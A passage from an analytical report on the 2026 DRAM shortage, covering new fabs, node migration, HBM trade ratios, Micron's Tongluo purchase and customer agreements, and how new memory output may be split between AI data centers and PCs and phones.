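|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | DRAM wafers, mainly for HBM | Over 20 trillion won | Began in early 2026, full by year-end | 董, October 2026 |
| Samsung P4, Pyeongtaek | DRAM wafers | No separate figure | New lines from the fourth quarter of 2026 | Longport, February 2026 |
| SK hynix Y1, Yongin | DRAM wafers | 31 trillion won, mostly without machines | First cleanroom in February 2027 | TrendForce, August 2026 |
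| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | DRAM wafers | Over 160 trillion won with Fab 2 | Production from the end of 2027 | The Financial News, February 2026 |
| SK hynix P&T7, Cheongju | Packaging only | 19 trillion won | Complete at the end of 2027 | Digital Today, January 2026 |
| SK hynix, Indiana | Packaging only | $3.87 billion | Second half of 2028 | SK hynix, April 2024 |
| SK hynix M17, Cheongju | NAND wafers | 19.1 trillion won | First cleanroom in December 2028 | TrendForce, August 2026 |
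| CXMT, ten fabs | DRAM wafers | Not reported | Most capacity by late 2028 | EconoTimes, November 2026 |
| SK hynix Y2, Yongin | DRAM wafers | 35.2 trillion won | First cleanroom in June 2029 | TrendForce, August 2026 |
| Samsung P5 Fab 2, Pyeongtaek | DRAM wafers | Included with P5 | No firm date, probably 2029 or later | TrendForce, August 2026 |
| Southwest hub, four fabs | Memory wafers | 800 trillion won | 2030s | AP, June 2026 |

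SK hynix expects DRAM demand to grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2027, about as fast as in 2026, and NAND demand to grow by a high-teens percentage. The company calls this "achievable" demand because it accounts for supply limits. It is in effect a forecast of how much the industry will ship, which is less than customers want.

A good part of the 2027 growth was already under way in late 2026. SK hynix expected to ship about 25% more DRAM bits in the fourth quarter than in the third, and Samsung expected to ship 15% to 20% more. If each company's share of revenue roughly matches its share of output, these increases alone would raise world DRAM shipments by about 14% in one quarter.

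Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM shipments rose about 4% probably compares the third quarter with the previous one. SK hynix's shipments rose about 10% between those quarters and Samsung's rose a few percent, which together would add about 4% to the world total. If shipments grew 25% over the full year, the 369% rise in revenue means the average price per bit rose to about 3.75 times its earlier level, not four and a half times.

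Suppose the industry shipped 100 units of DRAM in each of the first two quarters of 2026, 104 in the third and 118 in the fourth. The quarterly average is 105.5, so holding shipments at 118 throughout 2027 would make that year's total 12% higher than 2026's. The other half of SK hynix's forecast growth has to come from increasing output during 2027. P4, newer nodes in existing fabs and the fab Micron bought at Tongluo can contribute. ID1, Y1 and P5 will add very little that year.

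Most of the growth in DRAM bits in 2027 has to come from newer nodes, not additional wafers. SEMI forecasts that world DRAM capacity will grow by 4.8% a year, so producing 25% more bits would require about 19% more bits per wafer. That forecast may be too low, since M15X alone accounts for nearly all the net growth it implies for 2026. But even if capacity grew by 8%, makers would still need almost 16% more bits per wafer.

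New buildings should start to add significant capacity in 2028. ID1 could add 45,000 wafers a month during the year, and one full cleanroom at Y1 could add perhaps 75,000. Together that is 120,000, or 6.9% of SEMI's world total at the end of 2027. If P5 added another 75,000, the increase would be 11%, and makers would need only about 12% more bits per wafer to raise output by 25%. These figures rest on optimistic assumptions and describe capacity at the end of 2028, so buyers would get most of the benefit in 2029.

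Later additions could be much larger. Y1 has five more cleanrooms, and Y2, P5 Fab 2 and Micron's later fabs are all due around 2029 or 2030. Futurum estimates that the industry needs 78.9% more DRAM wafer capacity by 2030 to meet demand. That is almost 16% a year from 2026, more than three times SEMI's growth rate. Futurum thinks the announced fabs could just about provide it, but only if companies equip nearly everything they have said they will build.

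A small gap between supply and demand can have a large effect on prices. In February, Citigroup expected DRAM supply to grow by 17.5% in 2026 and demand by 20.1%, according to Longport. If the market started in balance, supply would fall only about 2% short of demand, yet prices had already risen steeply. Later forecasts of demand were higher, but a few percent more output from a fast ramp like M15X's could still make a noticeable difference to buyers.

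### Why the makers say more spending will not help soon

The Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung both told investors in October 2026 that they would spend much more in 2027, but that the shortage would continue. SK hynix expected it to last until 2030. Baburajan (2026) reports in *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* that Samsung, citing several research firms, expected tight supply through 2028 and forecast that AI demand would outgrow supply by more in 2027 than in 2026.

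Samsung argued that spending more in 2027 would hardly raise the number of bits it makes in 2028, because building a fab and getting wafers out of it takes so long. It also expected HBM to use more wafer capacity. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*, reports that the chips in HBM4E and HBM5 will be larger than their predecessors and have many more metal wiring steps. If a chip's area grows by 20%, about 17% fewer fit on a wafer. The extra steps also reduce the number of wafers a fab can finish.

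SK hynix similarly told investors that more investment and more fabs do not amount to more supply. HBM and other complex products take more resources to make, and the company said it was getting harder to increase bit output by moving to finer processes. This matters because the industry is relying on newer nodes for most of its growth in 2027.

Samsung's argument about time is right for buildings it starts in 2027, since SK hynix's schedule for Y2 has 23 months between the start of construction and the first cleanroom. The argument is much weaker for machines. SK hynix took about 14 months to get from the first machines at M15X to full capacity, so equipment installed in a finished cleanroom in 2027 can produce plenty of memory in 2028. Both Y1 and P5 should have cleanrooms ready for machines in 2027. The extra spending's effect on 2028 supply depends on the share that goes to equipment,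 and neither company gave a breakdown.

Like Micron, SK hynix and Samsung find it easier to sign long-term contracts when customers expect a long shortage. SK hynix had signed long-term agreements covering more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and Samsung had signed ten customers and was negotiating with ten more. Their interest in those contracts is a reason to be skeptical of the 2030 date, and nobody can forecast AI demand that far ahead with much confidence. The physical limits the companies describe are still real.

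The companies may also choose to add machines slowly. SK hynix said it would prepare basic infrastructure ahead of demand but invest in stages, depending on customers' commitments and profitability, 이데일리 reported. Investing in stages protects it from filling Y1 with machines just as demand falls. SK hynix could therefore have finished but partly empty cleanrooms in 2028, and could fill one in about a year if demand were still strong.

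## What can add memory sooner than a new fab?

Most of the DRAM that makers add before 2028 will come from buildings that existed when the shortage began. The largest gain comes from moving existing fabs to a newer process node. Makers can also buy a finished building, convert some NAND cleanroom space to DRAM, or keep making older products for longer.

### Newer nodes in existing fabs

A newer node makes each memory cell smaller, so more of them fit on a wafer. Micron began sending customers samples from its 1-gamma node in February 2025 and said that each wafer held over 30% more bits than one made on the previous node, 1-beta. A 30% gain requires each bit to take up about 23% less area, or be about 12% smaller in each direction. Micron achieved this partly by using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in production for the first time.

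The gain has fallen with each generation. Micron's launch announcements gave 40% for 1-alpha in 2021, 35% for 1-beta in 2022 and 30% for 1-gamma. EconoTimes reported a percentage gain in the mid-20s for 1-delta.

The capacitor is a large part of the problem. It has to hold enough charge for the chip to tell a 1 from a 0, and its capacity depends on its shape and on the insulating film inside it:

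capacitance ≈ film constant × plate area ÷ film thickness

A DRAM capacitor is an upright column, so its plate area is roughly its circumference times its height. If engineers make the column 12% narrower, they must make it about 14% taller to keep the same area. The columns are already dozens of times taller than they are wide, and taller ones are harder to etch straight and more likely to lean against their neighbors. A thinner insulating film would reduce the height needed, but it leaks more charge. The circuits around the cells also shrink less than the cells do.

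In March 2026, Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) listed "declining bits per wafer growth from node migrations" among the reasons DRAM supply could not grow faster. Three months later, Micron's finance chief told analysts that node migration was "yielding less", according to AllMind's transcript.

Converting a line also reduces output at first. Engineers have to clear wafers from the old machines, install and align the new machines, and run test wafers until enough of the chips work. As an invented example, suppose a line that makes 100 units of memory a month loses three months of output during conversion. Afterward, each wafer holds 30% more bits but the line finishes 5% fewer wafers, so it makes 123.5 units a month. It needs almost 13 months to recover the 300 units it lost, or 16 months if the new node adds only 25% more bits per wafer. Makers usually lose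 less than this by converting a few machines at a time. Still, a maker that is short of memory today has some reason to delay a conversion that would give it more next year.

Micron told investors that it was increasing 1-gamma volumes faster than it had for any earlier node, and that 1-gamma would make up most of its DRAM bits by mid-2026. If a new node goes from nothing to half of a maker's bits and replaces only the node before it, the average wafer holds about 13% more bits. A wafer that skips a generation, moving straight from 1-alpha to 1-gamma, holds about 75% more.

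Micron's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, rose by only a mid-single-digit percentage in the quarter that ended in February 2026 and a low-single-digit percentage in the next, according to Micron's June call. Together, that is perhaps 7% in half a year, while DRAM revenue nearly tripled. HBM production probably limited the growth in bits. In September 2025, Micron said that moving other products to 1-gamma would free its 1-beta lines to make more HBM, which needs more wafer area for each bit.

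The 1-delta node, due in the second half of 2027, will use EUV for more layers, which should save cleanroom space and print finer patterns. Micron has signed a multiyear agreement with ASML to supply the EUV machines. If 1-delta spreads about as fast as 1-gamma did, it will make up most of Micron's DRAM bits in late 2028, when ID1 should also be producing in volume.

### Buying a finished building

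On January 17, 2026, Micron announced that it would buy a fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, from Powerchip (PSMC) for $1.8 billion. Powerchip had opened the building in 2024 to make processors and other chips for customers, and had filled only part of it. The sale closed by March 15, ahead of schedule, and Micron (2026) said it would begin refitting the 300,000 square feet of existing cleanroom. The site is about 15 miles from Micron's main DRAM complex in Taichung, so experienced engineers from there can drive to it.

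The price of Tongluo is $6,000 per square foot of cleanroom, and Micron still has to equip the site. The new American sites come to $42,000 per square foot, including machines. The building commonly accounts for a fifth to a third of a new fab's cost, which would put the American buildings at about $8,000 to $14,000 per square foot. Micron may therefore have got a bargain, even before counting the time it saved and the land for a second cleanroom.

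Micron has brought the schedule forward since the purchase. In January it expected meaningful wafer output from the second half of 2027, according to Manufacturing Dive. In March it expected meaningful product shipments in its 2028 financial year, which begins in September 2027. By June it had moved those shipments to mid-2027, about a quarter earlier.

That is about 15 months from taking over the Tongluo building to selling memory from it. ID1 will have taken about 57 months from ground-breaking to its first wafers, and customers will wait roughly another six months before they can buy much of its output. Because Micron built ID1 slowly at first, Hiroshima is a fairer comparison. The first phase there has the same cleanroom area as the Tongluo building, but by Evertiq's dates Micron will wait about two years between breaking ground and installing machines, a wait it skipped at Tongluo by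 taking over an existing building.

Micron has not published a figure for wafer starts at Tongluo in 2027. It will have to start the first wafers by about the beginning of that year to leave time for processing and qualification before it ships products in mid-2027. The estimate of 90,000 wafers a month used earlier covered both cleanrooms, so the existing one would account for about 47,000. Powerchip had planned to make a similar number in the building, about 50,000 a month, though for other kinds of chip.

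If the first wafers are finished at the end of March 2027 and output then rises steadily for two years, Tongluo will make about 18,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, or 1% of the world's DRAM capacity. If the increase takes only one year, as it might with so many engineers nearby, it will make about 35,000, or 2%. At full volume, the existing cleanroom would have about 2.6% of world capacity at the end of 2028.

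Micron says Tongluo's second cleanroom, with another 270,000 square feet, will support EUV machines, which could mean that the first one cannot. If so, Micron would have to use the first cleanroom for 1-beta or older DRAM, or send wafers to Taichung for the EUV steps. A 1-beta wafer holds about 23% fewer bits than a 1-gamma wafer, so Tongluo's share of the world's bits would be smaller than its share of wafers.

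The second cleanroom will not add memory sooner than a new fab. Micron had begun building it by June 2026, and if it takes as long as the Hiroshima project, its machines will arrive in 2028.

The bigger problem with buying an existing fab is that few suitable ones are for sale. A memory maker needs a large cleanroom for 30-centimeter wafers, with enough power and water, preferably near its own staff. It also needs an owner willing to leave. Powerchip was willing because it was losing money, but most owners of modern fabs were using them. Powerchip also has to move its existing work out over time, so some of Micron's added capacity replaces capacity for other chips.

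### Turning NAND space over to DRAM

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all make both NAND and DRAM, and a cleanroom can hold either kind of production, but the machines are less interchangeable. NAND has many layers, so it needs more machines that deposit films and etch very deep holes, while DRAM needs more lithography. A maker that converts a NAND hall to DRAM has to remove much of the equipment and wait for replacements. SK hynix took about 14 months to equip and fill M15X, which was empty, so converting a hall full of NAND machines would probably take somewhat longer.

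M15X is the clearest named example of a maker choosing DRAM over NAND. SK hynix planned it as an extension of M15, a NAND fab, but decided in April 2024 to use it for DRAM. The company had not installed any NAND machines there, so it gave up future NAND output but no existing production. Micron told investors in March and June 2026 that some suppliers were redirecting NAND cleanroom space to DRAM, but it did not name them or say how much space they were redirecting.

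Converting NAND cleanroom space to DRAM could add a lot of supply. The world's NAND fabs process very roughly 1.4 million wafers a month. If DRAM and NAND wafers need the same amount of cleanroom space, every 1% of NAND space that makers convert adds about 14,000 DRAM wafers a month, or about 0.8% of DRAM capacity. Converting 4% would add more DRAM than Tongluo's existing cleanroom at full volume.

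But storage was running short too. Micron's average NAND price rose by a high-70s percentage in the quarter that ended in February 2026 and by a mid-80s percentage in the next, so it more than tripled in six months. Its DRAM price rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level. Both figures include a shift toward more expensive products. Data center demand probably raised NAND prices more than conversions did, but taking cleanroom space away from NAND made the shortage worse.

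A conversion may not even help AI data centers, the customers who want DRAM most, because they also buy huge numbers of solid-state drives, partly to hold key-value caches that don't fit in DRAM. Micron's revenue from data-center drives more than doubled in each of those two quarters. NAND prices were rising faster than DRAM prices, so makers had less reason to convert more space, and Micron was planning its new NAND fab in Singapore.

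### Older memory and smaller makers

Continuing to make DDR4 is the fastest option, because the lines are already running and customers have approved the chips. But this mostly keeps supply from falling, because the big makers had planned to switch many of these lines to newer products.

Memory makers produce fewer bits when they keep lines on an old node instead of converting them. A wafer on 1-alpha holds about 43% fewer bits than it would on 1-gamma. In September 2025, Micron expected extended production of DDR4 and its low-power equivalent to slow the move to newer nodes and limit supply growth in 2026. But more DDR5 doesn't help a carmaker that has designed a part around DDR4. By moving 1-alpha DDR4 production to Virginia, Micron can supply such customers while keeping fewer of its Taiwanese lines on the old node.

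Older memory can also help PC buyers, but only if their machines accept it. A DDR4 module does not fit a DDR5 slot, and the newest PC and server processors work only with DDR5. PC makers can keep selling models with older processors, and at 2026 prices some buyers would accept a slower machine, though operators of AI servers generally can't.

The smaller Taiwanese makers could take over more of the DDR4 market, but they have little capacity. If they together account for 4% of world output (Nanya, the largest, has about 2% of industry revenue), raising their output by a quarter in a year would add 1% to the world's supply.

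Particle.news' *Micron Closes Purchase of PSMC's Tongluo P5 Fab* reports that Micron has begun helping one of them, Powerchip, with processes for specialized DRAM at Hsinchu as part of the Tongluo deal. Better processes should give Powerchip more bits from each wafer, though it also has to find room for the work it is moving out of Tongluo.

### Could they cover the gap?

The table compares the routes with ID1. The shares of wafers use the same forecast of world capacity as the earlier estimates for ID1.

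| Route | Time to output | Possible addition to world DRAM | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer nodes | About a year to reach half of a maker's bits | 11% to 13% more bits per wafer if every maker does this | Smaller gains, output lost during conversion |
| Tongluo, existing cleanroom | About 15 months from purchase to shipments | 1% to 2% of wafers at the end of 2027, 2.6% at full volume | Few suitable buildings for sale |
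| NAND space | Roughly 14 to 18 months | 0.8% of wafers for each 1% of NAND space | Less NAND |
| Older DRAM and smaller makers | Immediate on existing lines, up to a year for more output | About 1% of bits | Fewer bits per wafer, limited uses |
| ID1, for comparison | About 57 months to first wafers | 1.3% of wafers at the end of 2027, 4.7% at the end of 2029 | Construction, then qualification |

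Memory makers have already counted most of these gains in supply forecasts. Micron expects the industry's DRAM bit shipments to grow by a low-20s percentage in both 2027 and 2028, according to EconoTimes, and newer nodes have to provide most of the 2027 growth. Micron's plans also already include Tongluo.

Nobody knows how much memory customers would buy if they could get it, but even a modest gap between demand growth and supply growth adds up. Suppose supply and demand start out equal, demand grows by 30% a year, and supply grows by 22%. Supply falls about 6% short after one year and 12% short after two. The gap would be larger if there were already a shortage at the start, as in 2026.

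Micron does not expect the faster routes to be enough. 鲍 reports that in September 2026 the company told investors that supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that it could not see when the market would balance, even with the industry's planned new DRAM cleanrooms. Micron benefits when customers believe this, but its own record is consistent with the forecast. Its shipments were growing far more slowly than customers wanted, even though it was using newer nodes, a purchased building and extended DDR4 production at the same time.

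The faster routes can slow the growth of the gap before the greenfield fabs are running, but they are very unlikely to close it. Makers could expand only one of them much further, by converting more NAND space to DRAM. Making up even a 6% DRAM shortfall that way would take about 7.5% of the world's NAND capacity, and with NAND prices more than tripling in six months, few makers would want to give up that capacity.

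## Will the new output go to AI memory or to PCs and phones?

Data centers will probably get most of the memory from the new fabs, and PCs and phones should get a smaller share. Much of the data center memory may be ordinary server DRAM rather than HBM. A maker does not have to decide the mix of the two when it designs a fab, because HBM and conventional DRAM start on the same kind of wafer.

### One fab, either product

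A fab can make DDR5 and HBM wafers in the same cleanroom, with most of the same equipment and on the same process node. Micron builds HBM4 on 1-beta and plans to build its successor, HBM4E, on 1-gamma, which it already uses for DDR5 and phone memory. Each product needs its own chip design, and HBM wafers need extra machines for the vertical connections.

A memory maker chooses which product to make when it starts a wafer. If it changes the mix today, the change will reach customers in about four months for conventional DRAM and six for HBM. That is slow for a buyer who needs memory now, but much faster than building a fab.

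A memory maker can switch production from HBM to conventional DRAM more easily than the reverse. DDR5 doesn't need stacking, so the maker can leave some HBM equipment idle. To switch to HBM, it needs more of that equipment, enough packaging capacity and a product that customers have approved.

It also matters little which Micron fab makes which product. If Boise makes HBM chips, Micron can use lines in Taiwan or Japan for DDR5. The supply of each depends on how Micron divides its total wafer output.

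### The trade ratio

The trade ratio is how many bits of conventional DRAM a maker gives up for each bit of HBM. In December 2025, Micron put it at 3 to 1 against DDR5 and said it would increase with each generation. MarketBeat reported that Micron's finance chief gave a similar figure for HBM3 in February 2026 and expected higher ones for HBM4, HBM4E and HBM5. By May, Micron's head of operations was putting the ratio at "more than three" for HBM in general, Otto reported.

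The most specific figures came in August from Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer. TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) reported that he put the ratio at 3 to 1 for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, and nearly 4 to 1 for HBM4E, which Micron plans to produce in volume in 2027. All these figures come from Micron, and its rivals' ratios may differ, but Samsung's expectation of larger chips for HBM4E and HBM5 is consistent with a rising ratio.

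When Micron began publishing the ratio in 2024, it compared HBM with DDR5 made on the same node. HBM can displace more DDR5 than that ratio suggests, because Micron makes HBM4 on its 1-beta node, and its newer 1-gamma node yields 30% more bits per wafer. If Micron could have made 1-gamma DDR5 on those lines instead, a ratio of 3 would rise to 3.9. But it would first have to convert the lines to 1-gamma, so 3 is the better figure in the short run.

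### Why HBM takes more wafer area

An HBM chip is larger than a DDR5 chip with the same capacity because it needs extra area that doesn't store data. It has to fit thousands of vertical copper connections, and designers keep transistors away from them because the copper strains the surrounding silicon. The chip also has to read many groups of cells in parallel to send out a lot of data at once, and each group needs its own control circuits.

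Makers also lose more HBM chips after the wafer is finished, because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. As a hypothetical example, suppose an HBM chip takes 2.3 times as much area per bit as DDR5, and each of the 12 layers in a stack is good 98% of the time. About 78% of the stacks then work, so the trade ratio is 2.3 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.9.

Newer generations make both problems worse. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as HBM3E, and customers want taller stacks. With 16 layers in the same example, only 72% of stacks work and the ratio rises to 3.2. If each chip also grows by 20% without holding more bits, the ratio reaches 3.8. The vertical connections also don't shrink as quickly as memory cells, so they take up a larger share of the chip with each new node.

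Micron makes the base die for HBM4 in its own fabs, but TSMC will make the one for HBM4E. This should help Micron a little, because a 12-layer stack of HBM4E will take 12 chips from Micron instead of the 13 that HBM4 takes.

### What 10% more wafers could do

Let h be the share of wafers that makers use for HBM and r the trade ratio. Compared with using every wafer for conventional DRAM, the number of bits they produce is:

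total bits = (1 − h) + h ÷ r

If a quarter of the wafers go to HBM at a ratio of 3, the total is 0.75 + 0.083, or about 0.83. Making HBM thus costs the world 17% of the bits it could have had. (A quarter is a rough guess for the industry as a whole. Samsung may have been using 38% by the end of 2026.)

Now suppose the industry adds 10% more wafers. The table shows how much each kind of output would rise.

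| Use of the new wafers | HBM bits | Conventional bits | All DRAM bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for HBM | 40% | 0% | 4% |
| All for conventional DRAM | 0% | 13% | 12% |
| Same mix as before | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A new fab could therefore help AI companies a lot without directly helping anyone buying a laptop. It could also add less conventional DRAM than planned if the ratio rises. If r goes from 3 to 4 and AI companies want the same amount of HBM, makers need a third of the original wafers for HBM instead of a quarter. Even if they used all the remaining wafers, including the new ones, for conventional DRAM, its output would rise by only 2%.

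At the earlier estimate of 90,000 wafers a month and the example of 1,600 gigabytes per wafer, ID1 could make 144 million gigabytes of conventional DRAM a month, enough for 9 million PCs with 16 gigabytes each. If HBM takes four times as many wafers per gigabyte, the fab could instead make 36 million gigabytes of HBM, or a million stacks of 36 gigabytes. Nvidia's Rubin processor uses eight such stacks, so this would be enough for 125,000 processors a month.

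### What Micron says Boise is for

Micron has not reserved its Boise fabs for AI memory. In September 2026 it told investors that its fabs in Idaho, New York and Virginia would supply DDR, low-power DRAM and HBM, according to 鲍's transcript. It listed customers ranging from data centers to makers of PCs, phones, cars and medical equipment, but did not say how much each would get, so the split between AI memory and PCs and phones is still unclear.

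Micron's packaging plans reveal little more. Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) said that HBM packaging would come to the United States only once the American fabs were making enough DRAM wafers. The first wafers could still be for HBM, because Micron can send HBM chips from Boise to its packaging plant in Singapore.

In June 2026 a Micron executive told analysts that the company aimed to keep its share of the HBM market in line with its share of the DRAM market over time, according to AllMind's transcript. The executive also said Micron wanted to keep supplying every kind of customer. But Micron expects HBM demand to grow faster than demand for conventional DRAM through 2028. If it keeps to its target, HBM will take a growing share of its wafers.

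Suppose a maker starts with a quarter of its wafers in HBM. In one year its HBM bits grow by 40%, its average trade ratio rises from 3 to 3.5, and it adds 10% more wafers. HBM now needs 41% of the original number of wafers, which leaves 69% for conventional DRAM, down from 75%. That is 8% fewer wafers despite the added capacity, so only newer nodes could keep the supply of conventional bits growing.

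Custom HBM may tie up wafers for longer. From HBM4E on, Micron plans versions for particular customers, including one it is developing with Nvidia. Sadana expects customers to use only one or two suppliers for such projects because each design costs so much to develop and test. A customer with a single supplier can't easily switch, so Micron would find it hard to cut those deliveries if DDR5 became more profitable.

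### The end of Crucial

Micron had already shown that consumers were the buyers it was most willing to give up. On December 3, 2025, Micron (2025) announced that it would stop selling products under its Crucial brand, which had supplied memory kits and solid-state drives to the public for 29 years. It kept shipping to shops until the end of February 2026 and promised to honor warranties. Sadana said data centers had caused a surge in demand and that Micron wanted to improve supply for its "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments."

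Micron still sells memory to the companies that make PCs and phones, although some people thought it was leaving consumer memory altogether. Its Mobile and Client unit, which handles those sales, took in $11.5 billion in the quarter that ended in May 2026, about three and a half times as much as a year earlier.

The exit hurts people who build or upgrade their own PCs. They now depend more on module makers such as Kingston, Corsair and Team Group, which buy memory chips and assemble them into kits. Micron could bring Crucial back if demand from data centers fell, but its plans for Boise show no sign of this.

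### The strategic customer agreements

Micron's strategic customer agreements commit a large part of its output to specific customers in advance. Micron announced the first in June 2026, and the table shows how they had grown by the end of September.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Share of Micron's business | About 20% of DRAM volume and a third of NAND volume | Over 35% of revenue through 2030 |
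| Value | At least $100 billion from 14 of the agreements | About $150 billion of contracted sales still to deliver |
| Deposits and other financial commitments | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Latest end date | 2030 | 2031 |

The shares in the two columns are not directly comparable because Micron gave volumes in June and revenue in September. The dollar values also differ. *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027* (Li, 2026) put the June agreements at $100 billion, but that figure counts only the revenue from 14 of them at their minimum prices. Micron expects the agreements to cover half or more of its revenue once it has signed all the ones it plans.

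The June agreements typically run for five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, but those with the car industry generally run for three. Customers commit to set volumes and in return know how much memory they will get. This matters more than usual in a shortage, when they may not be able to buy memory even if they can pay for it.

Most of the largest agreements also set a maximum and a minimum price. The maximum for existing products is the market price in the second quarter of 2026. The minimum is high enough to give Micron a better gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) than in the best quarter of any past boom. The maximum doesn't fully protect customers, because Micron can negotiate a premium for new products such as DDR6 and later generations of HBM.

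By September, about three quarters of the expected revenue from the agreements was covered by set pricing terms, mostly with a floor and a ceiling. Micron and its customers will periodically renegotiate prices for the rest based on the market. New talks were starting from higher prices than in June, so customers that signed early got a better deal.

When market prices rise above the price ceilings in its agreements, Micron earns more from buyers without an agreement, so it has a reason to deliver only what it has promised and sell the rest at the market price. Smaller buyers can still get some memory this way, but they pay more and can't count on the next delivery.

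Advance commitments may leave little of the new output for other buyers. 鲍 reports that customers had committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output by the end of September and that most negotiations were already about 2028. The 75% probably includes ordinary yearly contracts, such as those for HBM, as well as the strategic agreements. Since ID1 should not supply much memory until 2028, customers may buy a good part of its first year's output before the fab finishes a wafer. Micron said in June that customers valued its plans for American supply and that the strategic agreements reflected this.

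### Which customers signed

Micron said its first 16 agreements to sell memory in advance covered consumer products and cars as well as data centers, so memory sold this way will not necessarily go to AI. The customers were four very large companies, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller ones from the car industry.

Fortune (2026) described the four largest as hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centers. Micron called them only "very large customers" when it announced the agreements. Since all nine smaller customers were in the car industry, at least one of the other seven must buy memory for consumer products. It could be a large phone maker or one of the medium-sized companies.

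Phone makers differ greatly in what they can pay for memory. On Micron's June call with analysts, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research said Apple had in effect advertised that it would pay full price for DRAM and pass the cost on to its customers. A company selling $1,000 phones may be able to do that, but it is harder for the maker of a $150 phone, because an extra $50 for memory is a third of the phone's price.

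The agreements with car companies may help an industry that has often been a low priority. Cars need much less memory than data centers, but their demand is growing. Micron expects cars with fairly advanced driver assistance to make up more than 20% of all cars in 2026 and 40% by 2030, and says they have over five times as much memory and storage as an average car. Memory chips for cars will also compete for wafers with those for PCs and phones.

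### Consumer memory became the most profitable

In 2025, Micron had a financial reason to favor AI customers, since they gave it much higher margins. By early 2026, they no longer did. The table shows the operating margin for each part of the company, which is the share of revenue left after production, research and other running costs. The figures come from Micron and Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

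| Quarter ending | Cloud Memory | Core Data Center | Mobile and Client | Automotive and Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 46% | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| August 2025 | 48% | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| February 2026 | 66% | 67% | 76% | 62% |
| May 2026 | 78% | 83% | 86% | 75% |
| September 2026 | 76% | 85% | 88% | 79% |

Cloud Memory includes HBM and other DRAM sold to the largest cloud companies. Core Data Center includes memory sold to other data-center customers and solid-state drives sold to all data-center customers. The table therefore does not separate HBM from conventional DRAM, but it is consistent with HBM having become less profitable than conventional DRAM. In the September quarter, Micron's HBM revenue grew faster than its total revenue, while Cloud Memory's margin fell slightly.

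Margins understate the difference, because a maker short of wafers cares most about what it earns from each one. At a trade ratio of 3, HBM has to sell for three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and stacking adds further cost.

In July 2026, PC DDR4 chips cost $24 per gigabyte on contract. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so a 36-gigabyte stack would have to sell for 36 × 3 × $24, or about $2,600, to earn as much per wafer. Korean press reports in late 2025 put the 2026 price of HBM4 at around $560 a stack. DDR4 was unusually scarce, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but conventional DRAM at half that price would still have earned more than twice as much per wafer as HBM4.

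Micron therefore had a strong reason to move wafers from HBM back to conventional DRAM in 2026, but it had sold all its HBM for the year in advance and could not move many without breaking contracts. It also had longer-term reasons to keep making HBM. A supplier that fails to deliver to Nvidia may lose its place in Nvidia's next generation of chips, and the extra profit from DDR5 will last only as long as the shortage.

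Micron may have less reason to switch back to conventional DRAM in 2027. By September, it had agreed on most of its 2027 HBM supply at much higher prices, which it said was narrowing the gross margin gap with conventional DRAM. A smaller gap makes it easier for Micron to keep expanding HBM, but if conventional prices keep rising, the gap could widen again before HBM prices can follow.

### High margins have not brought the memory back

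Micron was shipping less memory to PC and phone makers while earning more from them. Tom's Hardware reported that Micron's Mobile and Client unit was the only one that shipped less memory in the September quarter. The unit's shipments had also fallen in the quarter that ended in November 2025.

Production costs can be used to estimate roughly how far the shift had gone because, unlike revenue, they do not rise when Micron charges more for the same chip. From the quarter that ended in May 2025 to the same quarter in 2026, the cost of goods sold (revenue minus gross profit) fell 39% in the Mobile and Client unit, from about $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion. It rose 65% in Cloud Memory, 58% in Core Data Center and 17% in Automotive and Embedded.

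Mobile and Client's share of Micron's production costs fell from 44% to 24%. Cheaper production per bit explains some of the 39% fall, and HBM's high cost inflates the figure for Cloud Memory. The costs also include NAND. Still, differences this large are hard to explain unless Micron moved a lot of its output from PCs and phones to data centers.

This also helps explain the 88% margin. PC and phone makers were bidding for a small amount of memory, so the price rose until some stopped bidding. The high price could not bring back much supply because Micron had already promised most of its wafers to other customers.

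### Why servers may get the next wafers

If Micron makes less HBM than planned, the wafers could easily go to servers. PC and server modules can use the same DDR5 chips, so Micron doesn't have to choose between them when it starts a wafer. The margin in Core Data Center was only three percentage points below that in Mobile and Client, and cloud companies can offer larger orders and deposits.

Servers could also absorb more memory than they are getting. In June 2026, Micron raised its forecast for server sales growth that year to a high-teens percentage, and in September it expected similar growth in 2027. It explained that customers were putting somewhat less memory in each server than it had expected, so that they could build more servers from a limited supply. When more DRAM becomes available, these customers can use it to increase the memory in each server before any of the additional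 supply reaches PCs.

Phones face the same competition because data centers now use low-power DRAM too. One processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system uses 1.5 terabytes of it, as much as 128 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

PC and phone makers would have a better chance of getting the new memory if data centers ran short of something else, such as electricity or AI processors. Servers waiting for a grid connection don't need memory yet. Consumer demand should also recover quickly if prices fall, since many people have put off replacing their devices. Micron expects this delayed demand to help its sales of PC and phone memory over time.

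### What buyers received in late 2026

In September, Micron expected unit sales of PCs and phones to fall in 2026, possibly by 10% or more. It still expected industry revenue from them to grow, because buyers of expensive models were paying more. Micron said it was concentrating on those models, so memory supply may recover for flagship phones and high-end laptops well before it does for cheap ones.

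Module makers were in a worse position. In September, Han (2026) reported in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* that new long-term agreements were set to worsen the shortage the following year. Han's sources included Gerry Chen, general manager of Team Group. When a memory maker promises more of its output to large customers, firms like his have to share what remains.

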